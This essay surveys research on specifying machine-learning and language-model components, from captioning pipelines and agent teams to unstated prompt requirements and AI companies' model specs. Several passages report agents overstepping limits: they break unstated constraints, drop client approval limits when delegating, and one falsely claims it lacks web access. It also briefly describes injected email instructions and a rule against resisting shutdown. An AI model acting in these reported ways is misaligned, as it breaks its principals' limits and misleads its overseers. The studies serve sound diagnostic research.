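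For a photograph of a cake with no blender in it, the system returned the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had returned the word "blender" with a score of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. The detector's maintainers could say that 0.57 signals doubt. The language model's maintainers could say that the detector gave their model the word, and the ranker's maintainers could say that none of the other leading captions was much good.

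A specification for the detector could have settled the dispute. If it had required 57 percent of words scored 0.57 to be in the picture, occasionally reporting a blender that wasn't there would not have been a fault, and the later components would have been responsible for handling the uncertainty. But nobody had specified what a score of 0.57 meant.

Nushi and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to test which components of an image-captioning system were to blame for its errors. They paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output by hand, fed the corrected output back into the system, and had workers rate the resulting captions.

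| Output that workers corrected | Photographs with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The designers had assumed that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the ranker helped more. The most expensive version of the experiment, which corrected all three parts, cost $1,850, which is little compared with the cost of months of work on the wrong component. However, the experiment measures how much a perfect repair would help, and some parts may be much harder to improve than others. The ranker also has an advantage because it comes last, so no later component can undo a correction to it. Even so, for 19.2 percent of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among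 the ranker's top ten.

### Improvements that make things worse

Another photograph showed a teddy bear in glasses with a keyboard. The system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", and the detector had listed a computer that was not there. After the computer was removed from the list and the correct words were set to full confidence, the new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to the caption. Nushi and colleagues call this a non-monotonic error, meaning that improving a component made the system's output worse.

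The table may show the same thing. Correcting the detector's activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. That is a difference of seven photographs in a thousand, which inconsistent ratings could explain. The workers' separate marks for language are stronger evidence. When the detector's whole output was correct, captions became more accurate, but their average mark for language fell from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5.

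Overall, though, the components of this captioner were less entangled than the teddy bear example suggests. Correcting each one alone gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while correcting all three together gained 29.1. Three teams each correcting one component separately would have improved captions on average but made some worse.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had described such traps in a 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, and summarised them as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input to a model shift, retraining may change the weight the model gives to every other input. The principle also applies to training settings and the choice of data.

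Even a majority vote among models can become less accurate when the individual models become more accurate. Suppose three classifiers vote on 100 messages. Each misclassifies ten, but no two misclassify the same one, so the majority is always right. The developer then improves two of them until each misclassifies only five. If both misclassify the same five, the majority is now wrong on those messages.

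Sculley and colleagues also warn against correction cascades, in which a developer trains a small model to adjust the output of an existing one. Suppose the broadband company notices that the shopping site's classifier, which treats any score above 0.5 as positive, scores polite messages too high. The message about the missing cable gets 0.7, and a thank-you note containing "please" gets 0.95. The company subtracts 0.3 from every message containing "please", which gives 0.4 and 0.65, and both messages now go to the right place. The site later improves its classifier, which now correctly scores the two messages 0.4 and 0.75. But the company still subtracts 0.3, so the thank-you note drops to 0.45 and goes to the complaints desk. An accumulation of such corrections can produce what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate harms the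 whole system.

The shopping site could hardly have prevented this, because it didn't know the broadband company existed. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. Within a company, these may be other teams that find a model's output in a log file and build on it without telling anyone. The paper recommends access restrictions or explicit service agreements, because engineers with a deadline will otherwise use whatever signal is most convenient. A producer who lets anyone download a model gives up most of this control.

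### Two blog plugins

Kästner and colleagues accept much of this but deny that machine learning has created a fundamentally new problem. Software engineers already use the term "feature interaction" for unexpected behavior that arises when parts that work separately are combined. Telephone companies were struggling with it in the early 1990s. If a customer had both call forwarding and call waiting, for instance, the two features competed for any call that arrived while the line was busy.

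Another of their examples involves two plugins for a blog. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiley face. Each works as intended on its own. But if the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a face, and the weather plugin finds no tag to replace.

A better specification for either plugin would probably not help. If both required the author's original post, nobody could use them together. If both had to accept a post that other plugins had changed in any way, neither could guarantee anything about what the author wrote. Nobody can check every combination in advance either, since 20 plugins allow more than a million. Conventional engineers therefore don't have the clean separation assumed in the argument against learned components, but most of their systems work anyway.

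Kästner and colleagues recommend borrowing the methods that made this possible, starting with tests of the whole system. Each plugin could come with a test that must pass whatever else the blog is running, and the weather plugin's test would fail when the smiley plugin was turned on. A similar test for the captioner might require a short caption regardless of which objects the detector returns. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system, partly because controllers that all work as designed can still interact in ways that cause accidents.

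Isolation prevents some interactions. Android, for example, stops apps from reading one another's files and controls the channels through which they communicate. Learned components are fairly isolated because they normally exchange only inputs and outputs. Isolation would not have stopped the blender, which passed between components through the channels the designers intended.

Engineers can also choose a default rule for conflicts they have not foreseen. When the cruise control, the map and the emergency brake in a self-driving car give different speeds, the car can take the lowest. The broadband company could run two classifiers and send a message to the complaints desk if either labelled it negative, though the desk would then have more messages to handle. To set such a rule, engineers must know which error is safer. That is usually clear for speeds and complaints, but there is no safest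 caption. The captioner's designers instead trained the ranker to choose. Kästner and colleagues regard this as a learned way to resolve conflicts, and it may well have caught many other errors like the blender.

Their essay draws on decades of experience with telephones, phone apps and cars, but it reports no experiment that applies these methods to learned components.

### Teams of language model agents

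Developers now build many systems from agents, which are language models that work through a task in repeated steps and can use tools such as a browser or code editor. A prompt usually sets each agent's role, and agents often communicate with one another in ordinary prose. These prompts and messages are much less precisely defined than the captioner's lists of words and scores.

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) organises 1,642 recorded runs into 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) applied MAST to teams of agents that write software, and labelled the system design category "under-specification". In ordinary teams, this category accounted for 47 to 58 percent of failures, depending on the model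 and the task. A fuller specification would probably have prevented a smaller share, because system design covers more than missing requirements.

Mao and colleagues then gave each agent a list of what it must receive and produce, fixed the format of messages, and required a check before work moved to the next stage. When teams built on GPT-4.1-nano wrote short functions from a written description, under-specification failures fell from 137 to 39. When the same model had to build a whole program from a one-sentence request, they fell only from 48 to 46. With DeepSeek-V3, failures on the one-sentence requests fell from 39 to 18. The experiment introduced all three measures at once, so it can't show which helped. Requiring the coding agent to deliver code also doesn't clarify a vague request, because it doesn't specify what the program should do.

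These counts rest on one language model's judgement of what went wrong, and blame is no easier to assign here than it was with the blender. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that 75 percent of failures in its tests were silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer and reported no error. When several language models judged the same answers, they disagreed about the cause. Human experts face the same difficulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts each examined 289 runs, spending about half an hour on each of the longer ones. According to *MAADBench* (2026), that work showed that a failure often has several plausible explanations.

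Agents that work for different organisations come closest to the situation of the shopping site and the broadband company. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents could not see one another's files. They found no case of an agent checking another's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When other agents accept such a report, no agent tries again to reach the web.

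When one agent delegated part of a job to another, it also often dropped or altered limits that its client had stated, such as a maximum price or a need for approval. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, so the runs do not show how common each kind of failure is in practice.

### A safety document for eight programmers

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written specification for the whole system helps. They asked agents built on five of Anthropic's models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was to catch at least 95 percent of septic patients and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget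 covered treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both goals. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and by how much.

The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team in which a project manager divided it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of septic patients that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the lone agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. Teams ran the assembled program on real data less often, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Reviewing each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

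In one variant, the manager first wrote a safety specification and shared it with every coder. In another, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code. A third variant combined the two. The table shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of septic patients each variant caught than the ordinary team did.

| Model | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Lone agent |
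|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 | +59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +4.7 |

The document helped with every model, but for Opus 4.6 it closed only about a fifth of the gap. It did not lead agents to test the assembled program more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder's decisions more cautious, whereas most of the safety lead's benefit was associated with more testing and repairs. They did not assign those behaviours at random, so this causal explanation is less certain than the totals in the table.

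More caution is not always better. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but costs $4,000 per patient. Thirty-one percent of the runs achieved a perfect safety score.

The second task was a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation. The document raised its average safety score by about 5 points, while the lead's gain of 1.5 points was not distinguishable from zero. Using both raised the score by 8.5 points, and the lone agent scored 12.4 points higher than the ordinary team. With Mythos Preview, however, the document lowered the safety score by nearly 4 points, although that model had gained the most from the document on the sepsis task.

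## Prompts that leave requirements unstated

The sepsis experiment used only prompts to make copies of one language model act as a manager and eight coders. Downstream developers build most language model components this way, by writing a prompt that gives a general-purpose model one job.

Yang and colleagues use the example of a travel adviser. The developer prompts the model to give personalised recommendations in a friendly tone, avoid handling bookings, and clarify ambiguous preferences, but the prompt contains nothing about visas. When a customer writes "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July", the model could return an itinerary with or without a note on entry requirements. Both replies comply with the prompt, but border officials may turn away a customer who didn't get the note.

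The reply the customer gets depends on the model's defaults, the tendencies it acquired in training. Producers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give replies that people rate highly, a stage called post-training. If post-training favoured travel advice with visa reminders, the model will tend to include one without instruction. The developer did not choose these defaults and usually has no list of them. The model may therefore still meet an unstated requirement, and the developer's concern is how often it does so and how long that lasts.

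### Sixty requirements

Yang and colleagues measured both. They chose three tasks (giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each. Some came from prompts that companies and developers had published. For the rest, they had a language model brainstorm likely failures and look for faults in the outputs of smaller models. Three people per task then marked the requirements they considered important, and any requirement with at least one vote could stay. The travel list includes visa rules, weather warnings and a note when transport is seasonal.

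Each prompt consisted of a one-line task description and ten of the 20 requirements. The first contained requirements 1 to 10, the second 2 to 11, and so on around the list, so every requirement was present in ten prompts and absent from ten. A short program or another language model then checked whether each output met each requirement. A person reviewed 1,095 results from the language-model checks and agreed with 95.6 percent of them.

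Across three models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini), leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy on it by 22.6 percent on average and 93.1 percent in the worst case. But in 41.1 percent of cases, the models met the unstated requirement in at least 98 percent of outputs.

The models did best on unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and met 70.7 percent of them to that standard. They met 22.9 percent of unstated conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs, compared with 53.2 percent of those that always apply. The visa rule is conditional because it matters only for trips abroad. The checkers counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it did not apply, so a weekend trip within one country would count as a success for the visa rule. The 22.9 percent figure therefore probably overstates how well the defaults work on trips where the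 rule matters.

Developers do not seem to know which requirements need stating. They often included requirements the models would have met anyway and left out special cases the models handled badly. Without instruction, the models met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from published prompts, but only 21.5 percent of those that came from studying faulty outputs. Only 14.3 percent of the requirements in published prompts were conditional, compared with 40 percent of the whole list.

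A model's default behavior is also less stable than its behavior under explicit instructions. Accuracy on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as accuracy on a stated one, so a developer who adds a line about restaurants may lose the visa reminder. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the prompt omitted a requirement, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent in 5.9 percent of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim. Producers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so such a loss can occur even when the developer hasn't changed the prompt.

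The percentages depend on the tasks. On health advice and lesson planning, the models met just 25.1 percent of unstated requirements almost perfectly. The relative risk was similar, with large regressions in 4.3 percent of unstated cases and 2.3 percent of stated ones. All these prompts were synthetic, and no working developers took part.

### The trouble with stating everything

Putting all 20 requirements in the prompt is likely to reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues gave the models one requirement at a time, average accuracy was 98.7 percent. With 19 requirements in the prompt, it fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama.

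Some requirements conflict. In 11.4 percent of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5 percent. For example, an explanation that suits someone who knows little about code is less likely to describe how the code handles errors. Accuracy also fell where there was no obvious conflict. In the longest prompts, Llama's accuracy on mentioning transport options dropped by 63.9 percent, which the researchers attribute to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

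They therefore tried leaving requirements out on purpose. Their first optimiser searches for the best set of requirements to state in the prompt. It tries nine combinations, using earlier results to choose the next, and scores each by average accuracy on all the requirements, including those the prompt omits. A requirement that the model meets by default can therefore be left out without lowering the score. The second optimiser uses the requirements to rewrite the prompt, often grouping related instructions, with the same score as feedback.

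The first optimiser, starting from the 19-requirement prompts on Llama, raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. The second raised accuracy by 5.8 points, for an average gain of 4.8. Both gained less than one point on travel advice. In a further test on code explanation, an ordinary optimiser with the same dollar budget came within 0.2 percent of the second optimiser but took 2.8 times as long. Much of the benefit there may have come from spending more on the search.

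Both optimisers also need a complete list of requirements and a checker for each. The developer who forgot about visas has neither, and will probably discover the omission by reading outputs until one looks wrong. Suppose a requirement applies to a fraction a of inputs, the model violates it in a fraction v of those, and the developer notices a fraction n of the violations. To find it with probability p, the developer must read

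N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − a·v·n)

outputs. If a fifth of customers travel abroad, the model omits the visa note for half of them, and the developer never overlooks a missing note, then a·v·n = 0.1 and a 95 percent chance of discovery takes 29 outputs. If the developer overlooks half the missing notes, it takes 59. Each change to the prompt or the model can mean reading them all again.

Rewording a prompt cannot supply a fact that only the customer has. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, removed necessary information from school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini solved 96.4 percent of the complete problems but 1.1 percent of the incomplete ones, mostly because it declined to answer 94.6 percent of them. After one optimiser revised the prompt, the model declined 15.8 percent of the incomplete problems but still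 solved only 1.2 percent. The optimiser rewarded correct answers and gave no credit for declining, so the revised prompt removed most of the refusals, which were the only sign that information was missing.

### The same wrong program ten times

Code makes it easier to study how models interpret incomplete requests, because researchers can run two programs and see whether they behave alike. Several tools for detecting vague requests assume that an ambiguous request will produce different programs if a developer submits it repeatedly. If the programs behave differently, the tool asks the user a question.

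Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether a model given a flawed task description writes programs that behave differently from one another. They used MBPP, a set of 378 short Python exercises, with descriptions made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per exercise. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the exercises.

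All the programs agreed and were wrong on 23 to 55 percent of the flawed exercises, compared with 10 or 11 percent of the exercises with their original descriptions. One of these original exercises is to find the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number. Many programmers would have made the same choice as the models. A detection tool would struggle with this case because none of the ten programs reflects the author's reading.

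Ten samples are also too few to show that a model never produces a second reading. Under the same formula as for discovering a requirement, ten identical programs show with 95 percent confidence only that other readings occur less than about 26 percent of the time. Getting that figure below 1 percent takes about 300 samples, which would raise the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 exercises from $13 to $391. With 25 samples, the share of exercises with a single reading fell to between 23.8 and 61.6 percent, so some exercises that had shown only one reading in ten samples did have a second, rarer one.

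Richter and Papadakis then simulated a tool that asks questions when programs disagree, using a language model with access to the intended program as the user. On the ambiguous exercises, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still well below the 75.8 percent it achieved with the original descriptions. On 23 percent of the exercises, the tool delivered a wrong program without asking anything. Even when it did ask, its question could fail to address what made the programs wrong. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the tool will ask about empty lists.

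Worked examples in the description appear to reduce the harm from vague wording. Vague wording lowered success much less on two other benchmarks, which include sample inputs and outputs, than on MBPP.

### More detailed specifications

People can also be asked to think harder before the model starts. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write a Python program with ChatGPT-4o, either to suggest meeting times or to check whether resources could cover a set of requests. A third went straight to prompting. Another third first filled in a short template covering goals, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a "constraint-complete" template, which also had headings for invariants (properties that must hold in every valid run), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking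 rules. Afterwards, everyone had to add a new requirement, such as a ban on meetings that start after 15:00 on Fridays.

| Result | No template | Short template | Constraint-complete template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Tests of invariants failed | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Submissions that broke working behaviour after the change | 2 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
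| Share of previously passed tests that then failed | 0.58% | 2.38% | 0.70% |
| Participants' overestimate of their first score, in points | 22.8 | 5.7 | −22.2 |

The short template made little difference, while the longer one nearly halved the failures. The longer one also turned overconfidence into excessive caution, which is probably the safer error for someone about to install the program. But its headings closely match the categories the researchers used for their hidden tests, such as invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking, so it directed people towards what the tests would check. A developer's own template may not match the eventual failures so well. A simple comparison of the three groups found a significant difference (p < 0.001), but the longer template's advantage over no template was not significant in a model that adjusted for task and multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

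Twice as many submissions regressed in the constraint-complete group as in either of the others. Only eight submissions regressed in all, so the difference could easily be chance. Programs that pass more tests also have more working behaviour to break, and the group with the longer template lost a smaller share of that behaviour than the group with the short template.

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found, in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, that deleting a requirement can occasionally help. They removed one constraint at a time from programming problems and tested ten models. The share of correct programs fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, where a short comment is nearly the whole specification, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench problems include prose, input limits, format rules and worked examples that partly repeat one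 another, so a model can often recover the missing constraint from the rest.

The net change on LiveCodeBench was small because gains offset most of the losses. Per model, an average of 38.7 problems went from solved to unsolved, and 29.4 went from unsolved to solved. One of the newly solved problems required a program to find the shortest journey that visits every city on a road network without loops. A traveller who had to return home would drive every road twice, but one who can stop anywhere saves the longest route between two cities. The answer is therefore twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that route. In the worked example, the roads total 9 and the longest route is 7, which gives 11. In its failed attempt, the model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14.

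The description gave a maximum road length of a billion units, and a note beside the example warned of overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for its allotted memory. When the researchers deleted the limit on length, the model produced the correct method. In their view, the limit resembled text from other problems and led the model to a familiar but wrong solution. They attribute 35 percent of the improvements to constraints that triggered a wrong algorithm in this way, and 39 percent to constraints that triggered code that read the input in the wrong format.

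These explanations come from reading the programs afterwards, and almost any change of wording will alter some outputs. The paper reports 27 problems that improved in at least two models, which is about as many as chance would produce, though it treats them as evidence of a systematic effect. If the 294 improvements had been spread at random over the ten models and 1,055 problems, about 30 problems would have improved in two or more models. Individual constraints may well mislead a model, as the one about road lengths seems to have done, but a developer can't tell which ones in advance and has no good reason to delete requirements without testing the result.

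### Do newer models need less telling?

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and operate its tools. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and removed or blurred either the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They judged every run against the full original task.

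| What the agent was given | Finished the task | Obeyed all constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Key context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A developer will notice a missing goal because most agents visibly fail to finish without one. Agents that aren't given the constraints finish as often as before, but they break the rules nobody told them about. The designers deliberately supplied tools that could reach protected information, so the figure of zero is not an estimate of how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary use. It does show that these models' default behavior did not make up for leaving the restrictions unstated.

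Agents that research a question on the web and write a report can also produce normal-looking work that falls short. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that when the query lacked even one key detail, the reports often covered less of what the user needed, though their citations were just as accurate. Omitting the user's preferences usually mattered less.

Programming jobs give a similar result with even newer models. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received the client's incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then wrote the software alone. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67 percent of its programs passing every test. To isolate the effect of missing requirements, the researchers also ran two of the weaker models with no client to question, and again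 with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 percent of tasks without a client, 49 percent after questioning one, and 75 percent with the complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5, 39 and 71 percent. Some of the hidden requirements were details that no model could have guessed, such as the exact format of the output.

None of these studies repeats the sixty-requirement experiment, so the share of requirements that current models meet by default may have risen above 41.1 percent. Newer models may also handle long lists of instructions better. But better defaults can't supply information that only the client has.

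### Stating, asking and leaving it to the default

Models seldom ask for missing information without being told to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Models from 8 billion to over 120 billion parameters asked for clarification in fewer than 11 percent of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The rate varies between models. When *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking questions, GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The rate also depends on the harness. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, one harness produced questions in 26.6 percent of incomplete runs, and the other three in 8.5 to 10.7 percent.

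*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) suggests that missing details are harder to detect than ambiguities because the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, while nothing in the wording signals a missing detail. For example, "Paris" in "Book me a room in Paris" can mean two different places, but nothing in "Plan a 7-day China trip" shows that the customer's passport matters.

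The first thing to put in a prompt is therefore any limit on what the component may do. When a limit is missing, agents usually keep working and rarely ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimated that if someone had answered every question the agents did ask, success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent on tasks without a clear goal, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent on tasks with missing constraints. The model may not obey a written limit, so developers often enforce the important ones in code as well. Conditional requirements come next, especially where a failure is rare but serious, because defaults handle them badly and a developer who reads a few outputs is unlikely to see the problem.

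Clarifying questions are well suited to facts that vary by customer, and they work better when the developer tells the model what to ask about. Richter and colleagues used solved examples to generate checklists of what a good request should contain, such as whether a function may alter its input or must preserve the order of a list. With the checklist in its prompt, a model asked better questions, and its success on incomplete MBPP exercises rose by about 33 points over ten turns. The users were simulated, though, and real users may not know the answers.

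Questions about missing requirements should come before the work starts. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them to 15 models over several turns. Average performance fell from 90 to 65 percent, although the models eventually had the information they needed. They tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, attempt an answer too soon, and then build on that answer even after later details contradicted it. In the Upwork conversations between clients and freelancers that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69.2 percent of the requirements missing from the client's first request appeared in the first quarter of the exchange.

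Too many questions will annoy people. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes asking only questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and its precision score penalises needless questions about tasks that are already complete. No one is available to answer questions from the broadband company's mail sorter, so it needs a written rule for messages it can't classify, such as sending them to the complaints desk.

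Developers can reasonably rely on the default for matters such as layout, where the model already does well and a lapse does little harm. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of these unstated requirements and checking them whenever the prompt or model changes. The travel adviser's developer could then instruct the model to ask which passport the customer holds before planning a trip abroad, and to include the entry rules in the itinerary. If the prompt is getting too long, the developer could remove each existing instruction in turn and test whether the model still follows it.

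## AI companies' statements of how their models should behave

The travel adviser's developer had no list of the model's defaults, but some AI companies publish something close to one. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Each sets out how a model should behave for all users, before any developer writes a prompt.

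All three rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. The highest level consists of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither developers nor users can override. One of these rules prohibits the model from helping a user make a bomb. If a user asks to be roasted, the request conflicts only with a low-ranking policy on abuse, so the model should generally comply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes such low-ranking policies as defaults that help in many cases but won't suit everyone.

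Anthropic relies more on giving reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* reserves "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes behaviours and elsewhere explains what Anthropic wants and why, so that the model can apply broad principles to new situations. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's constitution*, let "operators", developers who build on Claude, loosen or tighten its defaults within limits that Anthropic sets. Operators cannot remove some protections for users. For example, Claude should still point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that many parts offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though the document also defines its terms, ranks its priorities and gives many examples.

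Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code itself ranks first, the operator's policies second and the user's preferences third (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Several clauses are specific enough to test. A model must never resist shutdown, and autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition. Text from a file, a web page or another AI system has no authority by default, so a mail sorter should not treat the words "mark this message as urgent" in a customer's email as an instruction. A model must also fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, so a program that calls the model has to handle refusals even when nothing has malfunctioned.

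### Targets and current models

A developer can't assume that a model on sale already behaves as its maker's document describes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully meet the new version and that it was still exploring ways to train them on it. Microsoft does not yet train its models on its draft. It plans a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

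The documents also cover fewer models than their titles suggest. Microsoft's code applies to its own MAI models but not to other developers' models that it hosts. Hennis points out that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, includes one MAI model, so a customer would need to find out which model provides a given feature to know whether the code applies. Anthropic's constitution covers the mainline Claude models but not some that the company trains for specialised uses.

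These documents also keep changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an earlier revision on 18 August, which clarified how a model should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about its limits. A developer who designs an application around a passage in one of these documents should keep a dated copy.

### Mrs Hale's paracetamol

Suppose a hospital builds an app that answers nurses' questions about medicines. By default, the model ends such answers with advice to consult a doctor, which doesn't help a nurse who is carrying out a doctor's orders. The developer therefore writes in the prompt: "All users are nurses on our wards. Give doses directly and leave out advice to consult a doctor." If the model's producer treats that advice as a default that developers can override, the model follows the instruction and leaves it out.

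A nurse then asks, "What's the most paracetamol I can give Mrs Hale in a day?" The usual adult maximum is 4 grams, but many hospitals set a lower one for patients under 50 kilograms. The model could answer "4 grams", give the figure with a warning about low body weight, or ask what Mrs Hale weighs. All three replies follow the developer's instruction and break no hard rule. The authority levels don't determine which reply the model should give, because no instructions conflict.

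OpenAI's updated Spec helps a little, since it says a model should work out what developers and users want rather than just follow their words literally. The hospital plainly wants safe doses, which counts against an unqualified "4 grams". But knowing this doesn't determine whether the model should warn or ask, and it doesn't supply the hospital's own limit for light patients.

The next question is whether Mrs Hale can take paracetamol regularly while she is on warfarin, a blood thinner. Paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a careful answer might include "check with the prescriber". It is unclear whether the developer has banned that sentence. The developer wanted to remove a line of boilerplate, and although this sentence also advises consulting a doctor, it is the substance of the answer. It is clear from the documents that a developer may change this default, but not how much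 of it the developer's wording has changed.

If someone writes, "I've just taken thirty of these", Claude's constitution requires it to give basic safety information or refer them to emergency services, regardless of the prompt. "What would thirty of these do?" is harder to handle, since it could come from a nurse treating an overdose or from a person contemplating one. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a similar case, in which Claude may give a user more latitude on maximum doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people can lie about this. Claude must judge whether one line in a hospital's prompt is good enough evidence.

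More worked examples could narrow such gaps if they resemble the difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers. Several considerations favour the same reply, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when those considerations conflict, as they do in the warfarin question.

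### Three hundred thousand dilemmas

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such gaps automatically. They paired values from a list of more than 3,000 and had a language model write requests for which no reply could fully serve both values. For the hospital's app, a pair might be brevity and caution. They sent over 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, then scored how strongly each reply favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

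Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence about any one company's document, because Google, for example, doesn't train its models to follow OpenAI's Spec. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, since the same published Spec applied to all of them. On requests where the five disagreed strongly, frequent violations of the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as on other requests. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which passages of the Spec a person should examine first.

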